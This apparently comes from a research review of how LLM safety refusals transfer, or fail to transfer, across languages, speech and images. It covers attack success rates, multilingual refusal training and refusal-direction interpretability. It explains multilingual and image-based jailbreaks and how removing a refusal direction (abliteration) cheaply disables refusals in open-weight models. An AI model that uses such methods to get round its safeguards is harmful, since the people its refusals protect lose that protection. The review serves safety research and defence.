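On the two image attacks that had worked best against GPT-4o, the guardrail cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 44% to 6%, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from 13% to 17%. The test included only 180 harmless requests, so this rise amounts to about seven more refusals, and the effect on ordinary users is uncertain. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used toolkit from NVIDIA, achieved a similar ASR of 7% but refused 42% of harmless requests.

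The guardrail also adds computing time, because a harmless request needs three model responses instead of one, plus a check for refusal. Under safety-capability parity, the model that does the restating should be at least as capable as the one it protects, which rules out a small, cheap model.

The guardrail also inherits the model's weaknesses in plain English, where GPT-4o still answered 10% of the harmful requests. If the restatement leaves out the harmful part, the original request goes through. The test used attacks designed before the guardrail existed, so the 6% doesn't measure how well the guardrail would resist someone trying to mislead the restating model.

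### Speech and images

Some newer models convert speech and text into similar internal representations, which could let them apply the same refusals to both. But *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that jailbreaks could carry over as well. "Alignment" here means similarity between representations, not good behavior.

They prove a limit on how much the behavior can differ. Let P_text and P_audio be the distributions of internal representations that a set of requests produces as text and as speech. Then:

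**if KL( P_audio ‖ P_text ) ≤ δ, the probability of a harmful answer differs by at most √(δ/2)**

If δ is 0.02, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. Once δ reaches 2, the limit is 100 points, so the theorem no longer rules out any difference.

Chen and colleagues then turned text jailbreaks into speech and tested both versions on five models. For one kind of jailbreak on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the estimated divergence was 0.02, and the average harmfulness score fell only from 0.84 in text to 0.75 in speech. On InteractiveOmni, the divergence was 3.40 and the score fell from 0.83 to 0.35. This fits the theory, but they published divergence estimates for only these two models. InteractiveOmni's score may also have fallen because it understood the speech less well.

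Plain harmful requests scored 0.04 on average in text and 0.05 in speech, so safe behavior carried over too. Close alignment evidently transfers whatever behavior the model already has in text to speech. The size of the gap depends on the measure, since the share of answers without a standard refusal phrase rose from 10% in text to 26% in speech, even though the answers were hardly more harmful.

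Refusals can also carry over to words in images. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models that accept images and found that refusal depended mainly on the text of the query. When harmful text appeared inside an image paired with a neutral query, the models refused 61% to 100% of the time. These rates are much higher than the 2024 result for Gemini 1.5 Flash would suggest, although the requests and judges differed. Images still had some effect. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of harmful text requests without an image, but 76.9% when a harmful image was added.

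An image can affect whether a model refuses a request even if the image contains no information. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares each request on its own with the same request plus a blank image, a photograph or neutral filler text. The filler helps separate the effect of an image from that of a longer input. The test includes both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound risky, so it can show whether a model has become better at recognizing harm or its willingness to answer has changed overall.

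### Government tests in ten languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest joint government test of input forms, which varied the language of the prompts. AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. They translated over 6,000 prompts from English and tested two open-weight models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, nonviolent crime and jailbreaking. Human annotators in each language judged whether the responses were acceptable.

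On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards outside English were usually slightly weaker, but were within about 10% to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. For at least one model, only about half of the responses in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable in that category. On privacy, however, English did worse than other languages, scoring about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

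The exercise also compared an automated judge with the human annotators. They disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In the most common type of disagreement, the response gave harmful information after a warning, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. These disagreement rates are as large as the safety gaps between languages. Vij and colleagues used the human labels for their results, but most languages had few annotators, and the results come from a single run.

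Other research gives reasons to check the judge. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study in which the consistency of automated verdicts across languages averaged only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Several other studies in that review never compared their judge's verdicts with human ones.

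The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, recommends validating judges separately for each language. It also recommends testing the model and the deployed product separately, because it's unclear whether failures outside English come from the model, the safety classifiers around it, or both.

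### Changed meaning and the English reversal

Even a correct translation can change what a prompt tests. In the government tests, the Canadian annotators found that a prompt meant to test copyright violations no longer did so, because the T. S. Eliot work it concerned was out of copyright in Canada. Images raise the same problem, since they may express an intention less explicitly than text. *MMAligner* (2026) addresses this by using two language models to check whether the paired prompts convey the same intent.

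The most thorough attempt to separate these effects is by Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. They sent 315 prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, and collected 1.9 million responses. To separate a model's weaknesses from a prompt's, they borrowed a method from educational testing. In simplified notation, the probability of a safe response is:

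**P(safe) = σ( a · [ (m + m_L) − (p + d_L + g) ] )**

Here m is the model's general safety, and m_L adjusts it for language L. The prompt's difficulty in English is p, d_L is the general difficulty of language L, and g is the extra difficulty of this prompt in that language. The parameter a is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If a is 1 and the expression in square brackets equals 2, the response is safe 88% of the time. Raising g by 1 lowers this to 73%.

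Bad translations explained only about 1% of the variation in g, but they caused some of the extreme cases. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Native speakers also examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found that in 12, the concept was foreign to the culture or the request came across differently. Of the 315 supposedly harmful prompts in the English original, 45 were mostly or entirely harmless.

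Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. Grok models, for example, gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Poor comprehension doesn't explain this, because Grok misunderstood only 2.2% of prompts overall, and correcting for that changed its results by less than a percentage point. Judge error is also an unlikely explanation, because the automated judge agreed with human evaluators on at least 93% of a sample of 300 responses. However, the 22 configurations are not independent, since they include all 16 Grok configurations, many of which are the same model with different sampling settings.

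Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, translated only part of each request into Chinese or Spanish, either the part asking for help or the part naming the harmful activity, and left the rest in English. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, refusal rates differed by about 5 percentage points or less depending on which part was translated, and none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Mistral Small 4 showed a significant difference of 13.7 points in Spanish, while GPT-5.4-mini showed almost none. These models are newer than those in most of the other comparisons, but they are not the leading models of late 2026.

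The checks that make a comparison fair can remove the most important cases. Zhou and colleagues started with 300 harmful requests but could use only 190. They lost 14 of the 17 chemical and biological requests that reached the automated check of meaning, largely because the checking model returned no verdict. In a sample of 185 responses, their automated judges agreed with people more often about whether a response was a refusal than about whether it was harmful.

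Under mismatched generalization, we would expect weaker safeguards in languages that are rare in safety training. GPT models often fit this pattern, with their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese, but Grok doesn't. Zhang and colleagues have no established explanation for the reversal. It could reflect different choices about helpfulness and safety in training, but outsiders can't test this by comparing finished models because they don't know what the models' safety training contained.

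## Training experiments: does safety taught in one language or medium carry over to others?

In a training experiment, researchers choose the safety data themselves and then test the model on languages or media that they left out.

### RefusEU: one language or twelve

In the most detailed recent experiment, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026), researchers trained two open-weight Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion (8B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters, on RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages. Because Llama models already refuse many harmful requests, which would hide the effect of new training, the researchers started from "abliterated" copies. Other developers had disabled refusal in these copies by removing the direction of internal activity associated with it.

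They built the dataset as follows:

1. A language model wrote harmful questions in each language, covering 14 categories of harm and ten styles.
2. The team kept the questions that two safety classifiers both judged harmful.
3. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a refusal to each question, and its abliterated copy wrote an answer.
4. The team kept a pair if both classifiers rated the refusal safe and at least one rated the answer unsafe.

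This produced 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test requests per language. Krasnodębska and colleagues then trained each model with DPO on four language mixes. They count English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, meaning plenty of text exists for training, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. The table gives the ASR.

| Training mix | Pairs | 8B, low-resource | 8B, all 12 | 70B, low-resource | 70B, all 12 |
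|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (abliterated) | 0 | 58.99% | 59.38% | 68.69% | 67.93% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.29% | 2.52% | 9.06% | 5.12% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.85% | 3.20% | 5.18% | 2.89% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.89% | 2.13% | 2.86% | 2.01% |
| Balanced, all 12 | 34,668 | 5.98% | 3.52% | 0.77% | 0.47% |
| Original Llama | – | 18.49% | 10.25% | 4.42% | 3.01% |

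English training largely carried over in both models. In the 70B model, however, it left an ASR of 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, while the balanced mix brought both below 1.5%. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the balanced mix gave the lowest rates for both models, but in their table it was the worst of the four for the 8B model.

They conclude in their abstract that training only in English is "insufficient to ensure cross-lingual safety", whereas multilingual data can improve safety. The first claim follows if "ensure" means a reliable guarantee, since a model that answers a fifth of harmful Slovenian requests is not safe in Slovenian. The second claim is harder to establish because the balanced mix had 12 times as many pairs as the English one. Every run made three passes through its data, so the balanced run also made about 12 times as many updates to the model. The 70B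 model's improvement could therefore come from more training rather than more languages. A fairer test would spread 2,889 pairs over all 12 languages, about 240 in each.

Two of the mixes are nearly the same size and differ only in whether they include English. Adding English lowered the 70B model's average ASR from 2.01% to 0.47% but raised the 8B model's from 2.13% to 3.52%. With one result per mix, it's hard to know how much of this is chance. Some individual results are odd. For example, the 70B model's ASR in Polish was 2.12% after training on English alone but 8.25% after training on every language except English, even though that mix included 2,889 Polish pairs.

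Another weakness is that the two classifiers that selected the training pairs also graded the final answers, with GPT-4o-mini deciding when they disagreed. Any kind of harm that both classifiers miss would be absent from the training data and uncounted in the results.

### Training in a single language

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each language separately. Each run used 2,889 pairs, so the amount of data doesn't affect the comparison. Training on English gave the lowest average ASR across the 12 test languages, at 2.5%, followed by French at 3.5% and German at 5.8%. Lithuanian gave 15.1% and Latvian 20.8%. After training in Latvian, the model still answered 35% of the harmful English requests.

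English training worked better than training in the language itself for seven of the 11 other languages, all but German, French, Czech and Slovenian. In Latvian, for example, the attack success rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training.

Safety training often transferred well between related languages. Training in Spanish left an attack success rate of 1.9% in Portuguese, and training in Czech left 3.9% in Polish. But training in Lithuanian left 13.8% in the closely related Latvian, higher than the 8.8% it left in French. How closely the languages are related seems to matter less than the model's proficiency in them.

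The pairs also differed in quality. A researcher reviewed machine translations of 100 pairs per language and found that every preferred answer was a safe refusal. The rejected answer was dangerous in 96 of the Polish pairs but only 57 of the German ones, so the German pairs showed a weaker contrast between good and bad answers.

Part of the 8B model's success may come from answering in the wrong language. Before the new training, it replied in the language of the request 91% of the time. This fell to 69% after English-only training and 68% after the balanced mix, whereas the 70B model almost always used the right language. The single-language runs suggest that answering in the wrong language is linked to a lower ASR. After French training, the model answered Slovak requests in Slovak 8% of the time and had an ASR of 1.9% on them. After Italian training, it answered in Slovak 79% of the time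 and had an ASR of 25.3%. The models trained on Lithuanian and Latvian don't fit this pattern, since they rarely answered in Slovak but still had a high ASR.

If the 8B model tends to switch to English when it refuses, a refusal learned in English would cover many languages without the model learning to refuse in them. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b similarly almost always gave the same short refusal in English, and its ASR was at most 2% in each of the 12 languages. Such a refusal prevents misuse but is less helpful to someone who can't read English.

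### Effects on knowledge and ordinary answers

General knowledge hardly changed. On Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test, neither model's average score fell more than about 0.3 percentage points below that of its abliterated version. The test covered nine of the 12 languages, plus Chinese and Korean, in this study.

The models' ordinary writing declined more. Krasnodębska and colleagues gave the models 50 harmless tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or making a polite request, and had another language model grade the answers from 1 to 5. In the low-resource languages, the 8B model's average score for correctness fell from 2.05 to 1.14 after English-only training and to 1.71 after the balanced mix. The 70B model's score fell from 4.15 to 3.48 after English-only training and to 3.31 after the balanced mix.

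Every training pair rewarded a refusal, and the study doesn't measure over-refusal, so some of the gains may come from a general tendency to refuse. A multiple-choice test of knowledge is unlikely to reveal that tendency, and the writing tasks don't resemble harmful requests closely enough to trigger it.

### Earlier experiments with languages

Before RefusEU, the clearest success for English-only training came from Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each consisting of a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then tested the models in 17 languages, generating 25 continuations of each prompt. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2%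 to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B.

The smaller models improved more, but this isn't good evidence about the effect of size. Li and colleagues think the likely reason is that they retrained all the parameters of the two smallest models but less than 2% of those of the larger ones. mGPT improved least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Transfer was better for languages in which a model could match English sentences to their translations. This ability is a sign that the model represents the two languages in similar ways.

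A model can avoid toxic words when continuing a text by making certain words less likely, but to refuse a request it has to recognize what the user wants. Li and colleagues point out that earlier studies found only limited transfer of refusals to low-resource languages and to Chinese.

Later work on refusals is also less encouraging than their result. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes a 2024 study in which safety training mainly helped languages that were well represented in pretraining, with limited gains in others. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports that after training with data only from high-resource languages, the remaining ASR ranged from 7% to 43% across three models and two multilingual tests, and depended heavily on the model.

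### OmniGuard: leaving out a medium

Experiments with images, video and sound can follow the same plan. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) built a safety classifier for text, images, video and audio by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni on more than 210,000 examples. To test transfer, they trained versions on three of the four media and tested each version on the medium left out of its training. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of flagged inputs that are harmful with the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags.

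| Medium tested | Medium included in training | Medium left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

Leaving a medium out lowered scores by at most 3.4 points. Zhu and colleagues report averages of 81.8 and 79.4, but these match the individual scores only if audio is excluded. With audio included, the averages are 77.5 and 75.8, so the gap is about two points either way. The scores themselves are less reliable than the differences between them, because the full classifier averaged only 77.2 on text in the main results.

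The audio result is only a partly independent test, because Zhu and colleagues made one of the two audio test sets by converting a text test set to speech. A classifier trained on text had therefore already learned about similar content. Leaving text out of the training data worsened performance on this speech, which lowered the score for classifiers trained with audio. This is why classifiers appear to do slightly better on audio when audio is left out of their training.

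Before any OmniGuard training, Qwen2.5-Omni could already process all four media and scored 78.8 on the converted speech, compared with 87.8 for the full 7-billion-parameter classifier. The experiment therefore tests whether safety training extends to a medium the model already understands, which is the situation that matters for mismatched generalization. But the task is to label inputs as harmful, and a chatbot might recognize harm in an image and still answer, so these results don't guarantee that refusals would transfer as well as classification does.

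### Is text enough for models that accept images?

Many vision-language models, which take both images and text, consist of an image encoder connected to an existing language model. All inputs pass through the language model, so safety training on text might also protect against harmful images. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two LLaVA models by applying "unlearning" to the language model only. Unlearning here lowers the probability of harmful answers, raises the probability of a refusal, and uses a KL penalty to keep answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

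Text-only unlearning worked well against attacks that combined images and text. In LLaVA-1.5, it cut the attack success rate from 75.7% to 7.5% on one set of attacks and from 37.5% to 1.8% on another, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions about images stayed at about 68%. Unlearning with both images and text took more than six times as long and left higher success rates, at 28.5% and 21.0%.

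Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that image data adds no benefit, but they used different harmful examples for the two methods. The text came from a broad collection of harmful questions and answers, while the image data came from FigStep, a small set of images of written requests. When they used supervised fine-tuning on JailbreakV, a more varied set of image attacks, the rates fell to 7.9% and 6.8%. They acknowledge that the range of harms the data covers seems to matter more than whether it includes images.

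Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, repeated text-only unlearning on three vision-language models (LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS). The attack success rate on FigStep fell below 5% for all three. They then tested the models on a more varied set of 90 images of written requests, including role-play, obfuscated text and other languages. Llama Guard classified 16% to 39% of the answers as harmful, depending on the model, and 58% to 69% contained no standard refusal phrase.

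The true rate of harmful answers is uncertain. Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack overstates the rate, because some of those answers are broken or repetitive text. Llama Guard understates it. In a comparison with human judgments, it missed 74% of the harmful answers that models gave after unlearning. The main results also don't give a rate for these 90 images before unlearning, so they don't show how much the training helped. They do show that a low attack success rate on one style of image can be misleading.

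Transfer from images to text was weaker. After unlearning on image attacks, LLaVA's attack success rate on 72 text questions fell from 36.1% to 13.9%, according to Llama Guard. InstructBLIP's rate afterward was 2.8% and IDEFICS's was 9.7%. Some of the questions were academic or industrial and had legitimate answers, so answering wasn't always a failure.

Balaji and colleagues attribute these differences to how the models connect images to the language model. InstructBLIP compresses each image into 32 tokens, which ties images and text closely together, while LLaVA passes image features through a simple projection. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there were only three models and they also use different image encoders. Changing the language model produced transfer to text, but changing the image encoder or the connecting layers alone did not.

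Balaji and colleagues also found that restricting unlearning to the parts of the language model with the most influence on the other medium could improve transfer. LLaVA's attack success rate on the text questions, measured with Llama Guard, fell from 13.9% to 1.4%, but the share of answers without a refusal phrase rose from 40% to 43%. They attribute this to broken answers, which are harmless but don't show that the model has learned to refuse.

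### Text against image training in a model that also hears

*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) compares text-only and image-text training on MiniCPM-o-2.6, an open-weight model that accepts text, images and audio. It uses two text-only training sets, HH-Harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF, and two that pair images with text, VLGuard and SPA-VL. The success rate counts only requests that the model understood.

| Training | Text | Image and text | Audio and text | Image, audio and text |
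|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| HH-Harmless (DPO) | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (DPO) | 7.8% | 50.4% | 36.5% | 51.8% |
| VLGuard (SFT) | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |
| SPA-VL (DPO) | 5.7% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 20.1% |

Text-only training helped everywhere, but rates stayed high wherever the input included an image. Training on the image-text sets worked just as well on text and better on audio, even though those sets contain no audio. SPA-VL and the text-only sets all used DPO, so the training method alone can't explain the gap.

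The sets also differ in content, so the researchers converted HH-Harmless and VLGuard into all four forms and trained a separate model on each version. Training on the same form as the test improved results only slightly over training on the original form. Much of the gap in the table may therefore come from the content of the examples rather than their form. Inputs that combined images, audio and text remained the hardest even after training on the same combination.

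*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison, in which audio models were fine-tuned on harmless questions, either as recordings or as transcripts of the same recordings. In AF3, the rate of successful attacks fell from 7.7% to 2.1% after training on transcripts but rose to 20.2% after training on recordings. In Qwen2.5-Omni, training on transcripts usually harmed safety more than training on recordings. The medium of the training data can evidently affect safety even when the content stays the same, but the direction of the effect depends on how the model processes sound.

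### What decides whether safety carries over

Of these experiments, only RefusEU trained models of very different sizes on the same data, and the larger model didn't transfer English refusals better. After English-only training, the 70B model's ASR in low-resource languages was almost three times the 8B model's, but the 70B model benefited far more from the balanced mix. Among released models, a larger one can still have a smaller gap between languages. When Krasnodębska and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models without further training, the 7B model had an ASR of about 17% in the low-resource languages and 6% in the others, while the 14B model had about 4% and 3%. The vision-language and audio models in these studies have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well text-only training would protect today's leading models.

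Adding training data in the target language or medium often helps, but less consistently than mismatched generalization would predict. Training the 8B model on Latvian pairs protected it less well in Latvian than training it on English pairs did, and converting the same examples to another medium barely helped MiniCPM-o-2.6. Covering a broad range of harms may help more than translating a narrow set of examples, although the 70B results suggest that a large model can benefit from both.

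How well safety training carries over to other languages probably depends most on what the model knew beforehand, including how closely it connects those languages with English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that this connection is weak for the languages it studies. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) finds that safety was higher to begin with in languages that share more of the internal pathways involved in refusal with high-resource languages.

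Earlier safety training is part of that prior knowledge. Abliteration had removed the RefusEU models' refusals, but it leaves most of what a model has learned intact, so the 2,889 English pairs may partly have restored an existing ability. Restoration can't be the whole explanation, because the 8B model ended up much safer in low-resource languages than the original Llama. But a model that had never learned to refuse might need many more examples and transfer what it learned less widely.

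## Studies of model internals: why refusal transfers or fails to

Training experiments can show that refusal transfers from one language to another, but not what inside the network makes this happen. To find out, researchers record a model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal representations, and change some of them while the model is running. If the same change stops a model from refusing in both English and Thai, its refusals in the two languages depend on something inside the model that both share.

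### Finding and testing a refusal direction

Researchers treat the list of numbers for each token as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the difference between two points as a direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model they studied. They recorded the activations just after the end of each instruction and subtracted one average from the other:

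**r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests**

The researchers computed a candidate direction for each layer and token position, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests.

A difference between averages is only a correlation. To test whether the direction causes refusals, the researchers changed an activation x in two ways:

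**adding the direction: x + r**

**removing the direction: x − (r̂ · x) r̂**

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Removal deletes the part of x that lies along r̂, so if x were (3, 4) and r̂ were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4). If a model stops refusing after the removal, its refusals depended on that direction. If it starts refusing harmless requests after the addition, the direction is enough to cause a refusal.

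Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In all of them, removing a single direction from the model's internal activations reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly changed most scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and it cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. Refusal training therefore offers little protection once the weights are public.

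However, this direction doesn't account for every refusal. After its removal, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without its default system prompt, but to only 22.6% with the prompt. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 11 kinds of refusal, each with its own direction. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for unclear requests or tasks beyond the model's ability. Removing one direction left other components of refusal in place.

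It's also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal direction while the model still represented the request as harmful. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts requests that a model refused with requests it did not refuse, which should therefore isolate refusal better than contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones.

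### Is the direction the same in every language?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated Arditi and colleagues' English prompts into 13 other languages. Removing the refusal direction derived from English prompts made models answer far more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, typically raising the share of harmful requests answered to around 90% or more. The directions from different languages were nearly parallel.

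Wang and colleagues use "safety-aligned" to mean languages in which the model already refuses reliably. Yoruba was the clearest exception among the 14 languages. Llama 3.1 8B answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba before any intervention, compared with 1.9% in English.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse after Ivanova removed each language's refusal direction.

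| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The model refused so few Bashkir and Tajik requests to begin with that the rates had little room to rise. Ivanova therefore divides each increase by the largest increase possible:

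**effect = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)**

By this measure, removing the English direction had an effect of 0.89 on Tajik requests, even though the rate rose by only 7 points. Removing the Bashkir direction had an effect of 0.01 on English requests and made the model refuse more Bashkir requests.

Ivanova concludes that directions from poorly aligned languages don't reliably control refusal in any language. The Bashkir results support this better than the Tajik results, since removing the Tajik direction had an effect of 0.30 in English and 0.63 in Belarusian. Some transfer from poorly aligned languages therefore occurs, though it is weak and uneven.

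The similarity between two languages' directions also did not reliably predict behavior. The Tajik direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer where Ivanova compared them, yet removing it raised the rate for English requests from 4.9% to 33.2%. The Bashkir and Tajik directions were more similar to the English one at other layers, so a comparison at a single layer can miss what two languages share.

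These results come from one model and machine-translated requests. Ivanova checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, as she didn't know the three languages tested. The rates include any answer that isn't a refusal, so some of the Bashkir and Tajik answers counted may have been confused rather than harmful.

### Why a shared direction isn't enough

Even if languages share a refusal direction, a model could still fail to refuse harmful requests in some languages because those requests don't activate it. Adding the English direction to Qwen2.5-14B cut the rate of non-refusal from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in these languages if something triggers the refusal. This doesn't show that the model recognizes the harm, because adding the direction makes models refuse harmless requests too.

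Wang and colleagues trace the failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups form tight, distinct clusters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. Yoruba scored higher than German, at 0.32, even though the model refused far less often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this mismatch to harmful Yoruba requests clustering tightly while lying close to harmless ones. The score is therefore not a dependable measure of how well the two groups are separated.

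In Ivanova's experiment, the scores matched behavior better. They were 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, and less than 0.1 for Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. Poor separation may explain the failures, but neither study changed the separation to see whether refusals improved.

### Shared safety pathways

A direction summarizes activity across a whole layer without identifying the neurons that produce it. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, researchers looked for those neurons and the links between them:

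1. For each language, they scored how much every neuron contributed to refusals of harmful requests and to ordinary answers.
2. They kept neurons that ranked in the top 3% of their layer for refusals but not for ordinary answers.
3. They linked neurons in neighboring layers if the two tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing the first also changed the second.
4. They defined the shared pathways as the links found in both English and another language.

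To test the pathways, they replaced the neurons' activity with its average on harmless text. In Qwen3-8B, this raised the non-English ASR on one set of harmful requests from 32.5% to 82.7%, whereas replacing the activity of an equally large random set of neurons left it at 32.7%. Replacing activity only in the shared pathways raised the ASR to 91.7%, more than replacing it in the full set that contains them. The pathways clearly matter for refusal, but the effects of their parts evidently interact rather than simply add up.

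The researchers then trained the models on harmful English requests paired with refusals, together with translations into other languages. They updated only the parameters associated with the English safety pathways, less than 1% of each model. The table compares this with other training methods by average ASR across 12 languages on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests. LoRA is a common method that trains a small number of added parameters.

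| Parameters trained | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 31.9% | 28.1% |
| Random pathways | 9.6% | 9.0% | 26.9% |
| All | 8.7% | 8.9% | 24.5% |
| LoRA | 2.5% | 5.9% | 24.9% |
| English safety pathways | 2.5% | 5.0% | 8.3% |

Training the safety pathways gave the lowest rate for Llama and Qwen3 and tied with LoRA for Gemma. In Llama, however, training random pathways achieved most of the improvement, so the evidence for choosing these particular pathways comes mainly from Qwen3. Qwen3's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound risky also rose from 1.6% to 5.6%.

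Safety carried over to languages missing from the training data. When the researchers left out each of five languages in turn, Gemma's average ASR on the missing language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. But training on English alone worked much less well for Qwen3, whose ASR on MultiJail was 23.4%, compared with 8.3% when the data included translations. It's unclear whether the English data helped, because the paper gives the untrained model's rate as 15.2% in one place and 28.1% in another.

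The researchers also offer a mathematical reason why English training might not carry over. For one small training step, the change in the model's loss on refusals in another language is approximately:

**change in loss ≈ −η · [ g_E · g_L + w · ‖g_L‖² ]**

Here η is the step size, and w is the weight given to examples in the other language. The gradients g_E and g_L show how changes to the shared pathways would affect the losses on English and the other language. The term with w can only reduce the loss on the other language. With English data alone, w is zero, and training reduces that loss only if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. English training can therefore fail to transfer even when the two languages share neurons, if they need different changes to those neurons.

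### When the danger is in the image

A similar gap appears between text and images. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) study requests whose text is harmless but becomes dangerous when combined with an image, such as a question about swapping the parts of "this mechanical item" next to a picture of a gun. They call the resulting loss of safety "cross-modal safety drift". In a pilot test, 98.3% of responses were safe when the text expressed the danger, compared with 53.3% when the image did.

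In a study of 200 failures by Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts text and images, the model seemed to overlook the dangerous part of the image in 37% of cases. In the other 63%, it responded to that part but didn't treat it as a safety concern. Most of the failures therefore happened after the model had taken in the relevant part of the image.

Xiao and colleagues paired the same unsafe image with explicitly harmful wording and with harmless wording that expressed the same intent. The model's activations for the two versions were similar in meaning but far apart along the refusal direction. Harmful words received 16.2% of the model's attention to text, while dangerous image regions received only 3.0% of its attention to images. These percentages are hard to compare because an image usually takes up many more tokens than a short question, so each part of the image gets a smaller share.

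Xiao and colleagues then tested whether the signal from text could make up for the one missing from images. They took the average activation on harmful text that the model had refused and subtracted the average on image-based requests that it had wrongly answered. Adding this difference to the activations for dangerous image requests made the model more likely to refuse them. At most layers, it had the same effect on harmless image questions. But at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 of Gemma 3 12B, just before the layers that most strongly controlled refusal, the effect was much larger for dangerous requests than for harmless ones.

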